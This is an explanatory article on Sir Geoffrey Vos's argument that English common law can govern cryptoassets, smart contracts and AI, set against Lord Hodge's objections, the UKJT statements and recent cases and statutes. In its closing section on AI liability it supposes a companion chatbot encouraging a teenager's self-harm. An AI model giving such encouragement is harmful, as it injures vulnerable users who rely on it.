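# Sir Geoffrey Vos on whether the common law can govern AI and digital assets

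## What does Sir Geoffrey Vos say the common law can do?

Sir Geoffrey Vos is a retired English judge who was Master of the Rolls, the second most senior judge in England and Wales, from January 2021 until 31 October 2026. Since 2019 he has argued that the common law, which judges build up case by case, can deal with new technology such as cryptoassets and artificial intelligence (AI). In his view, Parliament's role is to remove the few obstacles that judges cannot. A cryptoasset, such as bitcoin, the best known, is a digital asset that exists as an entry on a shared ledger and that its holder controls with a cryptographic key.

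Vos joined the bar in 1977 and practised in commercial and chancery litigation, which covers disputes over contracts, companies, trusts and property. He became a High Court judge in 2009, a Court of Appeal judge in 2013 and, in October 2016, Chancellor of the High Court, in charge of the courts that hear large business disputes. He held that post when he gave the 2019 speeches that contain the core of his argument. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, recalled in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary* (2026) that he had spoken about blockchain, AI and cryptocurrencies "well before the terms were commonplace". Sir Colin Birss succeeded him as Master of the Rolls in November 2026. Birss had earlier been the judiciary's lead judge for AI, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sir Colin Birss appointed Master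 of the Rolls*.

### How judges extend the law

English statutes leave large parts of private law, which covers rights and claims between people and businesses, to judges. *The Contribution of the Common Law and the Courts to Economic Prosperity* (Hodge, 2025) explains that lower courts follow the decisions of higher ones, and that the highest courts depart from their own decisions only in exceptional circumstances. (Lord Hodge, then Deputy President of the UK Supreme Court, had earlier raised the main objection to Vos's argument.) Precedent keeps the law predictable. The law still grows, because a judge who meets new facts looks for the nearest settled principle and asks whether it fits.

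Vos (2019), in *Cryptoassets as property*, discussed two cases that show how the common law can apply an old test for property to a new kind of asset. In 1965, in a dispute about a deserted wife's claim to stay in the family home, Lord Wilberforce said that a property right must be definable, must be something that third parties can identify and take over, and must have some permanence or stability. In 2012 Stephen Morris QC, sitting in the High Court, applied these criteria to an EU carbon emission allowance. He decided that the allowance was property because it had a unique reference number, its holder could transfer it, and it stayed in a registry account until someone moved it out.

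In the other case, from 2014, a company wanted to keep a customer's electronic database until the customer paid. English law gives that right to people who hold physical goods, but the Court of Appeal refused to extend it to the database. Lord Justice Moore-Bick saw "a powerful case" for changing the rule but thought the change was for Parliament. Lord Justice Davis pointed out that a new right would affect lenders and creditors who had arranged their affairs around the existing law, without giving them a say.

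Regulation is separate from private law. It consists of public rules, enforced by an authority, on what people may do and under what conditions. Private law determines whether the victim of a theft can get a bitcoin back from the person who now holds it, while regulation determines whether a company may run a bitcoin exchange and what checks it must make on its customers.

Vos's argument also involves the governing law of a contract, which is the legal system whose rules decide the parties' rights. The parties usually choose it, and it need not be the law of the place where either of them lives. Hodge gave the example of bonds worth $3 billion that Ukraine issued to Russia in 2013. The parties had put the trust agreement for the bonds under English law and the English courts, so the dispute over the loan went to judges in London.

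### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce

Much of Vos's influence on these questions has come through the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert body of judges, lawyers and technology specialists. The taskforce is part of LawtechUK, a programme funded by a Ministry of Justice grant, and its stated aim is to promote the use of English law for new technology. LawtechUK says the taskforce was founded in 2020, but it was already consulting the public in May 2019, with Vos as chair.

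The taskforce's main product is the legal statement, a document in which barristers set out what they believe English law already is on a disputed point. *The Launch of the Legal Statement on the Status of Cryptoassets* (Vos, 2019) describes how the taskforce produced the first of these, the 2019 statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Its members drafted a short list of legal questions and asked the technology industry, financial firms, regulators and lawyers whether these were the right ones. They received more than 140 written responses and held a public meeting. Four barristers then wrote the answers and took comments on their drafts from 29 experts. Their instructions were to state what the law is, leaving aside what they would like it to be.

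The taskforce also consults on drafts. Its AI statement of July 2026 covers liability for non-deliberate harm caused by AI. A team of six wrote the first version, and the UKJT invited comments on it in January and February, according to 5RB, the chambers of one of the drafters.

The *Legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* (Akka, Quest and colleagues, 2019) is not binding. Vos wrote in its foreword that it was not his role as a judge, nor the taskforce's, to endorse the contents, and that courts would in future have to decide some of the points themselves. He was also "sure" that the statement would demonstrate the common law's ability to respond. A body whose job is to promote English law has an interest in finding that English law can cope. Outside drafters and wide consultation reduce this problem but do not remove it.

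### The argument of the Liverpool lecture

Vos set out his position most fully at the University of Liverpool on 2 May 2019, six months before the first legal statement. He began with smart contracts, which are agreements that computer code performs at least partly without human action. People in finance had discussed them for years, but as far as Vos knew, nobody in any sector had made a complete legal contract of this kind. He offered one technical explanation, that the most useful programs worked as components of ordinary contracts. But he built his argument on a legal explanation, that mainstream investors would not put substantial sums into cryptoassets and smart contracts until they knew what rights they would have when something went wrong.

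Vos thought many programmers were mistaken to believe that the code already contained the answer to every dispute. People can misrepresent what code does, and programmers make errors, so someone will need a remedy that the code does not supply.

The lecture relies heavily on the claim about investors but gives little evidence for it. Vos referred to one industry white paper and gave no figures. Investors had other reasons to stay away in early 2019, and Hodge (2019), in *The Potential and Perils of Financial Technology*, listed several. The price of a bitcoin had risen from $1,000 to over $19,000 in 2017 and was back at about $3,800, and hackers had stolen $927 million from exchanges in the first ten months of 2018. Clear property rights help theft victims sue, but they don't steady the price.

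Vos then compared two ways of supplying the missing legal foundation. Parliament could write an entirely new statute for cryptoassets and smart contracts. That would need a full report and consultation by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, followed by a parliamentary process that would be long even "in normal times". In the spring of 2019, Parliament was deadlocked over Brexit. Vos also feared that a new legal and regulatory regime would discourage the technology it was meant to support. He preferred to "remove by legislation only the most fundamental legal impediments" and leave the rest to the common law.

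The impediments he had in mind included the 2014 database decision and a 2007 House of Lords ruling that limited the tort of conversion, a civil claim against someone who wrongly takes or keeps another's goods, to things one can touch. Parliament or the courts would have to deal with these decisions, and somebody would have to identify the basic feature that cryptoassets share. The government could then, "if needs be", legislate that anything with that feature is property. On smart contracts, he thought Parliament might reassure the market by confirming that code can form a binding contract, but he was "far from certain" that this was necessary.

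Vos accepted that some legislation might be needed. If cryptoassets turned out not to be property under existing law, he wanted a "quick and simple" statute, and he thought judges could work out the rest of the law from there. He has kept to this view. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls to the LawTech UK Conference*, Vos (2025) praised the bill that became the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 as "refreshingly short", and said that the UKJT would consider whether a statute was needed as part of its work on AI.

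Vos cited a precedent from 1770, when Lord Mansfield, whom many regard as the father of English commercial law, had to decide whether East India Company stock was "money". Mansfield held that it was not, but called stock "a new species of property, arisen within the compass of a few years". Vos admitted that Mansfield "may have been fibbing", because Londoners had by then traded stocks for 75 years, and legal treatises on investment securities did not appear until late in the following century.

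The case proves rather little. Mansfield accepted an unfamiliar asset as property in an ordinary dispute, but he did not work out the consequences, because he was asked a narrower question and answered no. The dates also weaken the example. If the legal status of stock really was open in 1770, the London market had grown up without an answer. Mansfield's working habits support Vos better than this ruling does. He invited the merchants who sat on his juries to dinner to learn how trade was done, as Hodge recounted, and helped turn commercial practice into rules of law.

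### Rights before regulation

Vos also argued that lawyers should establish what rights people have in a new kind of asset before regulators decide what people may do with it. He said the UKJT started from basic legal principles and worked forward to regulation and remedies, whereas many other jurisdictions had started with regulation and worked backwards. In Berlin that May, he had said more bluntly that some jurisdictions had fallen into "the trap" of thinking they could regulate what they did not fully understand, and that over-regulation could stifle innovation (Vos, 2019, *LawTech, Smart Contracts and Artificial Intelligence*). He thought the threat of over-regulation had helped to turn programmers against the idea of any legal basis for their work. He did not name any of these jurisdictions in the three 2019 speeches, so his criticism is hard to check.

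The point is sound for remedies. A court cannot order the return of a stolen cryptoasset, or say who gets it when an exchange goes bankrupt, until it knows whether the asset is property and who owns it. The point is weaker for regulation, as Vos's own reasoning in Liverpool shows. He said that ordinary securities can do harm, as the 2008 financial crisis demonstrated, but that whether they do depends on how they are regulated, not on their status as property. If that is right, a regulator can act against money laundering or the sale of fraudulent tokens before the property question is settled. Hodge mentioned in March 2019 that there were already proposals to bring more cryptoassets under the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, and to apply anti-money-laundering rules to them.

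### Lord Hodge's objection

In that Edinburgh lecture, on 14 March 2019, Hodge denied that judges could do what Vos would ask of them in Liverpool seven weeks later. He saw little difficulty with self-executing code, because English and Scots law judge a contract by what the parties appear to have agreed, and people who knowingly use such code have agreed to what it does. He was more doubtful about computers that learn and make bargains with one another, and most doubtful about tort.

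Hodge asked whether the producer of an automated trading system or the firm that runs it should pay when the system causes loss to a stranger. He also asked whether liability should be strict, meaning without proof of fault, or should depend on whether a person could have foreseen the risk. It is lawful to harm a competitor by trading better, so somebody must first decide which losses count as wrongs. Compulsory insurance might help, but it is unclear how much cover the law should require. The minimum cover for property damage in UK motor insurance was £1.2 million, and losses in financial markets can be far larger. Hodge said these were questions of legal policy to which the common law had no "ready-made answers".

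Vos therefore concluded that judges do not have "the institutional competence" to create a suitable legal regime for financial technology through case law. Their recognised task is to fill gaps between existing rules. The changes he had described required consultation and policy-making across several disciplines, which a court cannot carry out while resolving a dispute between two parties. He thought the law could cope, "but it will require legislation", together with new regulation and international agreement.

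In Liverpool, Vos quoted the central passage and called his own preference "adventurous" because of it. He answered by narrowing the judges' task. Once it was clear that a right recorded on a ledger is property and that code can form a contract, he did not see why the remaining questions would "not answer themselves", and the parties could settle any that were left by writing suitable terms into their code. This is a fair reply for contracts, since it leaves judges only the gap-filling that Hodge allowed them. The UKJT also supplies some of the consultation that a court cannot. But people outside a contract cannot write terms into it, and Hodge's hardest questions were about them. Vos did not address those questions in Liverpool, though Legal Futures' *Top judge tells business lawyers* reported that by November he was telling commercial barristers that the common law could also adapt to big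 data and AI.

Hodge softened his position slowly. A year after Edinburgh, Hodge (2020) called the UKJT's 2019 statement "authoritative" in *Technology and the Law*. But he still thought it "probably not practicable" to build a suitable regime for many of the new technologies through case law, because judges lacked the constitutional competence and the resources.

He illustrated the difficulty with a Singapore case. A fault on a cryptocurrency platform had led a customer's trading program to sell Ether at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform cancelled the trades. Most of the judges held that the cancellation broke the contract, because the programmer had not foreseen such a mistake or set out to exploit it. Lord Mance dissented because he thought any honest trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. The senior judges disagreed even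 though the program only followed fixed instructions. Hodge thought legislation would probably be needed for machines that trade autonomously.

By February 2025, in a speech in Brunei, Hodge sounded much more like Vos. He said that legislation "is a slow process", while the common law "is nimble" and can help to fill the gap, "in combination with state regulation", until Parliament acts. He gave the example of digital assets, which trial judges had treated as property when claimants asked for freezing orders. Higher courts had agreed, and the government had then brought in a bill to remove any doubt. Hodge called this "the common law at work". The judges had moved sooner than Vos expected. In Liverpool, Vos had accepted that a statute might have to come first.

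Hodge was lecturing on what the common law does for prosperity, a subject that invites praise, and his example came from property law. He did not return to the questions about liability to strangers that he had asked in Edinburgh, so it would go too far to say he had conceded. The UKJT did take up those questions. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the AI statement concludes that English law can largely deal with such harm without a special liability regime.

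## Did cryptoassets and smart contracts need new legislation?

Parliament has passed no statute on smart contracts, and the Law Commission advised in 2021 that none was needed. Parliament legislated for cryptoassets in December 2025, in a statute with one operative clause, six years after a High Court judge first gave full reasons for treating bitcoin as property. In 2023 it had also legislated for electronic versions of the documents used in shipping and trade finance, a change that judges could not have made themselves.

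### Why a bitcoin was hard to classify

English law traditionally divides personal property, which is roughly everything except land, into two kinds. A thing in possession is a physical object, such as a car. A thing in action is a right, such as a debt, that its owner can enforce by suing someone. A bitcoin has no physical form, and its holder has nobody to sue, because the participants in the Bitcoin system owe one another no legal obligations. In Colonial Bank v Whinney (1885), Lord Justice Fry said that the law "knows no tertium quid", or third thing, between the two. If he meant that all personal property must be one or the other, nobody could own a bitcoin.

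This matters most after a theft or a bankruptcy. A contractual right binds only the person who made the promise, but a property right in principle binds everyone. An owner can therefore claim stolen property from a stranger, and if a firm goes bankrupt while holding a customer's property, the customer generally comes ahead of the firm's creditors.

Two later cases made the position of cryptoassets worse. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), receivers had taken over a company in good faith under a charge that turned out to be invalid. The company sued them in conversion, including for the value of its contracts. Conversion is a tort of strict liability, so a person who deals with someone else's goods has to pay for them even if the mistake was innocent. Most of the Law Lords refused to extend this liability to contractual rights, as the High Court judge Cotter (2026) recounted in *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun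 Yung Li & Anor*. Lord Hoffmann thought it would be "an extraordinary step" to make honest receivers pay for purely financial loss. Lord Walker said reform had to come from Parliament, after the Law Commission had considered it.

The second case was Your Response v Datateam, the 2014 dispute over a customer's database. The Court of Appeal held that it was bound by OBG. Lord Justice Moore-Bick added that Colonial Bank made it "very difficult to accept" that any intangible property existed except things in action and patents. A lawyer advising a bitcoin investor in early 2019 therefore had a binding decision against one remedy and a strong hint from the Court of Appeal that bitcoin might not be property.

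### The answer in the 2019 statement

Akka and colleagues, who drafted the 2019 statement, thought that later lawyers had read too much into Fry's remark. Colonial Bank concerned shares that a borrower had deposited as security before he went bankrupt. Everyone agreed that the shares were property, so the judges had to decide only whether they were "things in action" under the Bankruptcy Act 1883, which kept such things out of the bankrupt's estate. Fry also used the term broadly, to include kinds of intangible property that the old common law had not known. Parliament had since assumed that there could be intangible property other than things in action. The Theft Act 1968 covers things in action "and other intangible property", and the Patents Act 1977 treats a patent as personal property but not as a thing in action.

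The drafters then applied Lord Wilberforce's four-part test from National Provincial Bank v Ainsworth, a 1965 case about a deserted wife. A bitcoin is definable and third parties can identify it, because anyone with access to the network can look it up on the public ledger. Third parties can also take it over, because the holder can use a private key, which is a secret number, to sign a transaction that puts the coin under the control of the recipient's key.

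Permanence, the fourth part of the test, is harder to establish. Bitcoin users treat roughly the last hour of transactions as provisional, and a dispute about the rules can split a system in two, each with its own ledger. The drafters still thought that an established system with many users was stable enough. Debts and other financial assets also last only until someone repays or cancels them.

The Legal Statement dealt separately with the objection that a bitcoin is only data. English courts are reluctant to treat information as property, because a person who passes it on still has it. The statement accepted that this was true of the private key, which is just a random 256-bit number. But the ledger prevents a holder from spending the same coin twice, so a person who transfers a bitcoin no longer has it, unlike a person who shares a secret or a photograph. The database in Datateam was ordinary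 information, and the court in that case had ruled only on remedies.

The drafters concluded that the law should in principle treat cryptoassets as property, but they also identified limits. Holders cannot place cryptoassets under a bailment, the arrangement that covers a coat left in a cloakroom, because bailment requires a transfer of physical possession. For the same reason, borrowers cannot pledge them, although they can grant a mortgage or charge over them. Cryptoassets are not documents of title, which carry ownership of something else. The ledger also does not settle who the legal owner is, because no statute gives it that force.

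If a thief sells a stolen painting, the owner can recover it even from an honest buyer. Akka and colleagues' boldest conclusion was that this rule would not apply to a cryptoasset, because a transfer on the ledger cancels the old coin and creates a new one, which belongs to the buyer. That may be an accurate account of the software, but it also determines which of two innocent people bears the loss. Akka and colleagues did not compare the two people's claims, so a court could reasonably want a better reason for the conclusion.

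### A ransom paid in bitcoin

The statement came before a court less than four weeks after it was published. A hacker had encrypted a Canadian company's computers and demanded a ransom, and the company's English insurer, AA, paid 109.25 bitcoins, then worth about $950,000. The insurer learned that 96 of them had gone to an address linked to Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange. It did not know who the hacker was or who now controlled the address.

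AA asked the High Court for a proprietary injunction, which forbids people to dispose of an asset that the claimant says it owns. The application depended on the coins being property. Otherwise the insurer might still have had a claim for money against the hacker, but it could not have claimed to own the coins at the exchange. According to the case summary in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), Mr Justice Bryan found that bitcoins met the Ainsworth test and adopted the drafters' reading of Colonial Bank. He granted the injunction on 13 December 2019 and ordered the defendants to disclose identities and addresses, in the hope of tracing the hacker through the exchange and the account holder.

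*AA* is a weaker authority than its fame suggests. At that stage the insurer had to show only that there was a serious issue to try. The judge heard the case without notice to the defendants, who might otherwise have moved the coins, so nobody argued that bitcoins were not property. He also relied on a 2019 judgment from Singapore, where neither side had disputed the point. In *Yuen v Li*, the defendant conceded it. English law reached the right answer quickly, but hardly anyone in these cases argued against it.

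### Contracts written in code

The drafters found smart contracts easier to deal with. A contract in English law needs an agreement, an intention to be legally bound, and consideration, meaning that each side gives something of benefit. Most contracts need no particular form, so they can be written in code.

The code will usually show what each side gives, but not whether anyone agreed to anything, because a program that can carry out a bargain can exist without one. To decide whether there was an agreement, a court looks at what people did. Suppose someone puts an investment program on a public ledger and advertises it, and a stranger transfers a cryptoasset into it. Akka and colleagues thought the two would have a contract, but probably not if the stranger had instead come across a badly secured test version.

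When a contract contains both code and ordinary prose, the court must first decide what purpose the parties intended the code to serve. They may have set out their obligations in prose and used code only to perform them. If the program then pays the wrong amount, it has failed to carry out the contract, and the prose determines what follows. Or the parties may have agreed to accept whatever the code does. Many contracts will have some terms in prose and others in code.

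The drafters expected that a court would rarely give a contract written only in code a meaning different from the code itself. The more flexible test in the Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021) is what a coded term would mean to a "reasonable coder", a person who knows and understands code. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the Commission distinguished this from what the code meant to a working computer. The two can differ when the code has a bug. If a programmer types a fee of 100% where the context indicates 1%, the computer will charge 100%, but a human reader may see the mistake.

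After the 2019 statement came out, the Ministry of Justice asked the Law Commission to look for gaps in the law. The Commission consulted for three and a half months and found, in *Smart contracts*, that existing law could support smart contracts "without the need for statutory law reform". It wanted further work on cross-border disputes and on deeds, the formal documents that some transactions require. It also expected judges to keep developing the law in small steps.

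Quoine v B2C2, a Singapore case about Ether sold at about 250 times the market rate, illustrates such a step. *Smart Contracts* (Castle, 2022) explains that the contracts were formed when one party's program offered to trade and the other's accepted automatically. A person who knows that the other side has made a serious mistake about a contract's terms may not be able to enforce it. But a program does not know anything, so the judges had to consider a person's state of mind instead. Most considered the programmer's, while Lord Mance preferred to ask what an honest trader would have thought.

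Both approaches adapt an old rule to new facts, and neither needs a statute, but they produce opposite results with a great deal of money at stake. People who trade by algorithm would have wanted to know beforehand which approach applied, but the courts could decide that only after someone had lost money and paid for an appeal.

### The 2025 Act

The Law Commission said that by 2023, when it reported on digital assets, the common law had "clearly moved toward" recognising a third category of personal property. It still recommended that Parliament confirm the category by statute, and it published a draft bill in July 2024, according to the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*. The bill became law on 2 December 2025.

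Under the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, a thing is "not prevented from being the object of personal property rights merely because" it falls outside both traditional categories. The Act covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It does not mention bitcoin, declare that any asset is property, set a test for the third category or list remedies, so judges still have to decide whether a given asset qualifies, who owns it and what a victim of theft can claim. In Liverpool, Vos had considered a statute that would treat as property anything with the basic feature of a cryptoasset, but Parliament only removed the objection based on Fry's remark.

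Trial judges had been deciding cryptoasset cases without the Act since 2019, and its main value is probably that it protects those decisions. Before December 2025, a higher court could still have read Colonial Bank strictly and upset them. At a reception to celebrate the Act, Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, made the modest claim that it removed uncertainty that "was previously thought to exist".

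### Stolen coins after the Act

The Act did not change OBG v Allan, as a judge confirmed within fourteen weeks in *Yuen v Li*. A man sued for conversion, among other claims, alleging that his estranged wife had secretly recorded him to learn the 24 words that unlocked his bitcoin wallet, and had then moved 2,323 bitcoins out of it. The coins were worth between £160 million and £180 million. She denied any involvement.

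His barrister argued that Parliament had deliberately left judges to work out how to protect the third category, and that it made no sense to recognise bitcoin as property but withhold a standard remedy. He pointed out that courts in New York, British Columbia and New Zealand had already extended conversion to electronic data or digital files. Mr Justice Cotter struck out the claim in March 2026 because he was bound to follow OBG and thought the majority's reasoning left no room for a third category.

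The man could still pursue other claims, including one for restitution of the coins, and Cotter thought it would "offend common understanding of property rights" if he proved the theft and recovered nothing. But conversion would have given victims a simpler route to recovery, according to CMS's *Victims of cryptocurrency theft cannot pursue claims in conversion*. The Law Commission had also identified a small gap in the other claims, where someone "burns" a token (puts it permanently beyond use). Nobody then holds the token, so the victim may have nobody to claim it from.

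The Commission thought that judges could fill this gap with a new tort that borrowed some elements of conversion, and Cotter left the possibility open. Whoever creates the tort will have to decide whether innocent people should be liable. Strict liability could catch an exchange that passed on stolen coins in good faith, and the Commission at one stage suggested limiting it with a defence for honest buyers. Courts elsewhere in the common law world have been willing to extend conversion, so the common law method does not rule this out. In England a precedent stands in the way, and several of the judges who set it thought, much as Hodge did about financial technology, that the change was too large for a court to make.

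### Why trade documents needed a statute

International trade has long relied on paper documents that carry rights. A shipping company issues a bill of lading for a cargo, and whoever holds the bill can claim the goods at the port, so a trader can sell the cargo while it is at sea by handing over the bill. This system depends on possession, and after OBG and Datateam no English judge below the Supreme Court could hold that anyone possesses an electronic file.

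The obstacle for bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay money, was the Bills of Exchange Act 1882. It defines "delivery" as a transfer of possession and the "bearer" as the person in possession. Akka and colleagues thought in 2019 that judges could not overcome those words "by interpretation alone". Many traders agreed to treat electronic bills of lading as if they were paper, but their agreements did not bind outsiders such as a rival claimant to the cargo. The common law can also recognise a new document of title if merchants' established custom treats it as one, but this was slow because a bank has little reason to adopt a document before it knows the law will protect it.

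The Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023, another Law Commission project, gives electronic documents the same effect as paper ones if they are on a reliable system. Vos listed the conditions in his March 2026 speech. The system must distinguish the document from copies and protect it from unauthorised changes. It must also ensure that no more than one person can control the document at a time, let that person prove their control, and end that control when they transfer the document. Paper documents were useful because they had these features. A judge could have approved a particular system in a dispute, but could not have drawn up general conditions and applied them to a Victorian statute.

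### The report on control

Control plays much the same role for digital assets as possession does for physical ones, but it is harder to recognise. The Law Commission therefore recommended in 2023 that a panel of specialists advise the courts, and the Lord Chancellor asked the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) to set one up. Lord Justice Zacaroli chaired it. The panel's guidance is meant to help identify who owns a digital asset or has an interest in it, according to the UKJT's *Report on Control of Digital Assets*.

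The panel published its work on 19 March 2026, nine days after the judgment in *Yuen v Li*, in which Cotter admitted that bitcoin storage was "not a familiar area to me". DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) describes the panel's central comparison, between a bank password and a bitcoin private key. A person who knows the password to a bank account does not control the money in the relevant sense, because the bank still owes the debt even if someone deletes the entry, but a person with the private key to a bitcoin can move it whatever a court has decided. In many arrangements control is less clear-cut, because several people may have to sign each transfer, a program may release the asset only on set conditions, or a custodian may hold the keys for a customer. The panel advised judges to examine how each system works in practice.

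Judges are free to ignore this guidance, as they are with the UKJT's legal statements. It may save them from basic technical errors, and it partly answers Hodge's complaint that courts lack the resources for such work. It also comes from a small group of people. Zacaroli was a member of the UKJT when it published the 2019 statement, and David Quest KC, who helped draft that statement, sat on the panel, according to 3VB's *UKJT Report on Control of Digital Assets published* (2026).

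### Vos or Hodge?

Events so far support Vos's view on property and contract. Judges used a test from 1965 to recognise cryptoassets as property, smart contracts have so far needed no statute, and the two Acts Parliament passed were short and narrow, as he had wanted. A detailed cryptoasset code written in 2019 might well have been out of date by 2025.

Hodge's point about institutions has also held up. Both Acts came out of Law Commission projects, with the slow consultation that he thought necessary and Vos had hoped to minimise. Judges were comfortable deciding whether a new asset fitted an old category. They declined to widen strict liability when a claimant asked them to, and the 2019 drafters expected them to hold back where a statute referred to possession. In Liverpool, Vos had singled out OBG v Allan as one of the few obstacles for Parliament or the courts to deal with. It was still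 in place in March 2026, when it defeated a claim over bitcoin worth more than £160 million.

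## Can existing English law deal with harm caused by AI, and what is left to regulation?

The UKJT's AI statement, published on 7 July 2026, relies mainly on the existing rules of contract and negligence. It also acknowledges gaps, and the Law Commission is consulting on changes to product liability law that would close the largest one. But private law mostly applies after someone has suffered harm, so it leaves open what companies may build and release.

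### What the AI statement covers

Matthew Lavy KC led the six drafters. According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, the experts they consulted included Lawrence Akka KC and David Quest KC, who had helped draft the 2019 statement. Lavy told the Law Gazette that this team, too, had kept to the law as it stands. The drafters knew of no English case that had applied negligence to an AI failure, so in much of the 130-page document they predict how judges would extend older decisions.

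The drafters defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists the features the drafters expected to cause difficulty in court: the link between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque, and the user has little control over the result.

They considered only harm that nobody intended. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, one of the experts they consulted, lists the other subjects they left out: data protection, intellectual property, competition claims, the use of AI by public authorities, the formation of contracts by AI, and the economic torts, which protect businesses against some kinds of unlawful interference. Hodge had asked in 2019 which losses should count as wrongs when automated traders compete, and the exclusions leave part of that question unanswered.

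### Who can be sued

AI has no legal personality in English law, so a claimant has to find a responsible person or company. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This rule applies when an employee uses AI carelessly, but it cannot make anyone liable for an AI system's own acts, because only a legal person can commit a wrong.

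Some organisations also owe a non-delegable duty, meaning they remain responsible for protecting certain people even when they hand the work to someone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the drafters added this topic after the consultation. They give the example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even though it took all reasonable care, and it would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, point out that such duties are rare. They summarise the Supreme Court's test as still requiring negligence by the outside contractor, so the patient may have to prove that the developer was careless.

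Between businesses, the drafters expected contracts to settle most questions of liability. They saw "no special difficulty" in a contract about AI, and there is little legal reason to disagree, but the result depends heavily on bargaining power. A&O Shearman describe application developers as a "squeezed middle", because their customers may demand promises that they cannot get from the developer of the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which the application is built. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. Vos had suggested in Liverpool that parties could settle open questions by writing suitable terms, but in this market the stronger party will often write them.

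Where no contract applies, the main legal claim is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Professionals already owe such a duty to their clients and patients, and using AI does not lower the standard. The drafters thought it would probably be negligent to use a new system without checking that it suits the task, or to rely on its output without human oversight.

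A professional may also be negligent for not using AI. The drafters' examples, given in Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), include a radiologist who does without an affordable and highly effective system for finding tumours, and an auditor who does not use AI to check a very large number of similar transactions for fraud. A&O Shearman thought that professionals should normally choose their own tools. But negligence law has always measured professionals against what their competent colleagues do, so the standard rises as those colleagues change their methods, which is how Vos says the common law works.

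### A chatbot for teenagers

In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) gave an example of how these rules might apply to people with little bargaining power. He told an audience in Sydney in August that app developers "may well be liable" if they market chatbot friends to teenagers without taking enough care over how the bot answers questions about subjects such as self-harm. He did not discuss anyone else's liability. The question of the developers' liability could arise if, for example, a 15-year-old asked such a chatbot about self-harm, received encouragement and suffered an injury.

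The application developer faces the greatest risk of liability. It targeted teenagers, so it would struggle to argue that their questions about self-harm were unforeseeable, and the drafters thought that developers of narrowly targeted applications were likely to be liable. It could not avoid this liability through its terms of service, because English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

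A court would have to decide what a careful developer should have done, looking at industry guidance, expert evidence and the developer's testing. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* argues that the standard of care for AI assistants is poorly defined because the products are so new. It adds that data protection law gives users only general information about how a company processes their data, not an account of how an assistant behaved in their case. The first family to sue would therefore have to pay to establish the standard, and do so with limited evidence.

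The foundation model developer is in a better position. The drafters thought that in most circumstances it would not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of its model. People can use a general-purpose model in so many ways that a claimant may struggle to show that a particular use was foreseeable. That reasoning is weak here because companion chatbots are a familiar product. The developer's stronger argument is that the app company chose the audience and was responsible for the controls. It could not rely on that argument if it had offered the chatbot to the public itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because it would then also be the application developer.

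The user in this case is also the victim, and a court can reduce damages for contributory negligence if the claimant was partly at fault. The drafters' example is a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. They thought private users were less likely than businesses to be at fault, and a court would probably be slow to blame a distressed teenager. A business, by contrast, will probably be responsible for false information that its customer-service chatbot gives to customers if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf.

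### Misuse and autonomous acts

The drafters distinguished deliberate misuse by an outsider from harm an AI system causes autonomously. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) recounts that they compared a developer whose model a criminal misuses to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer knows that some people stab others, but the criminal's decision normally breaks the chain of causation. A developer might still be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it knowingly released a dangerous system without suitable safeguards. The drafters thought such cases would be rare, and rarer still for general-purpose models. A&O Shearman doubted the comparison because misuse of an AI model can do far more widespread damage.

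Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the drafters thought it "highly likely" that the developer or the business deploying the system would be liable for autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The word "kind" matters because unpredictable output is part of what the drafters mean by AI. A developer would nearly always avoid liability if it only had to show that it did not expect the particular act, but would often be liable if the court asked whether it could have expected that general type of act. The drafters also accepted that courts may find it difficult to impose liability for highly autonomous systems without developing the law of tort further, which makes "highly likely" look too confident for the most advanced agents.

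### Gaps in the law

If an AI system causes harm even though everyone took reasonable care, the drafters wrote, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which usually means the victim bears the loss. The main exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for death, injury and some property damage caused by defective products. The drafters thought it would generally apply to AI only when the AI forms part of a physical product. The owner of a defective household robot could therefore claim without proving fault, but someone harmed by the same software on a phone could not.

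Lavy replied that "in the real world there's a user" who decided to deploy the AI, and that this decision usually causes the harm. That identifies a possible defendant but does not show that the defendant was careless, so the gap remains. Whether victims should be compensated when nobody was at fault is a policy question of the kind Hodge raised in 2019, and the drafters did not try to answer it.

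The other gap is proof of causation. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's breach, which is hard if nobody can explain why a system acted as it did. The drafters suggested that experts could rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards and compare the results. The court could also draw inferences against a defendant that had failed to keep records.

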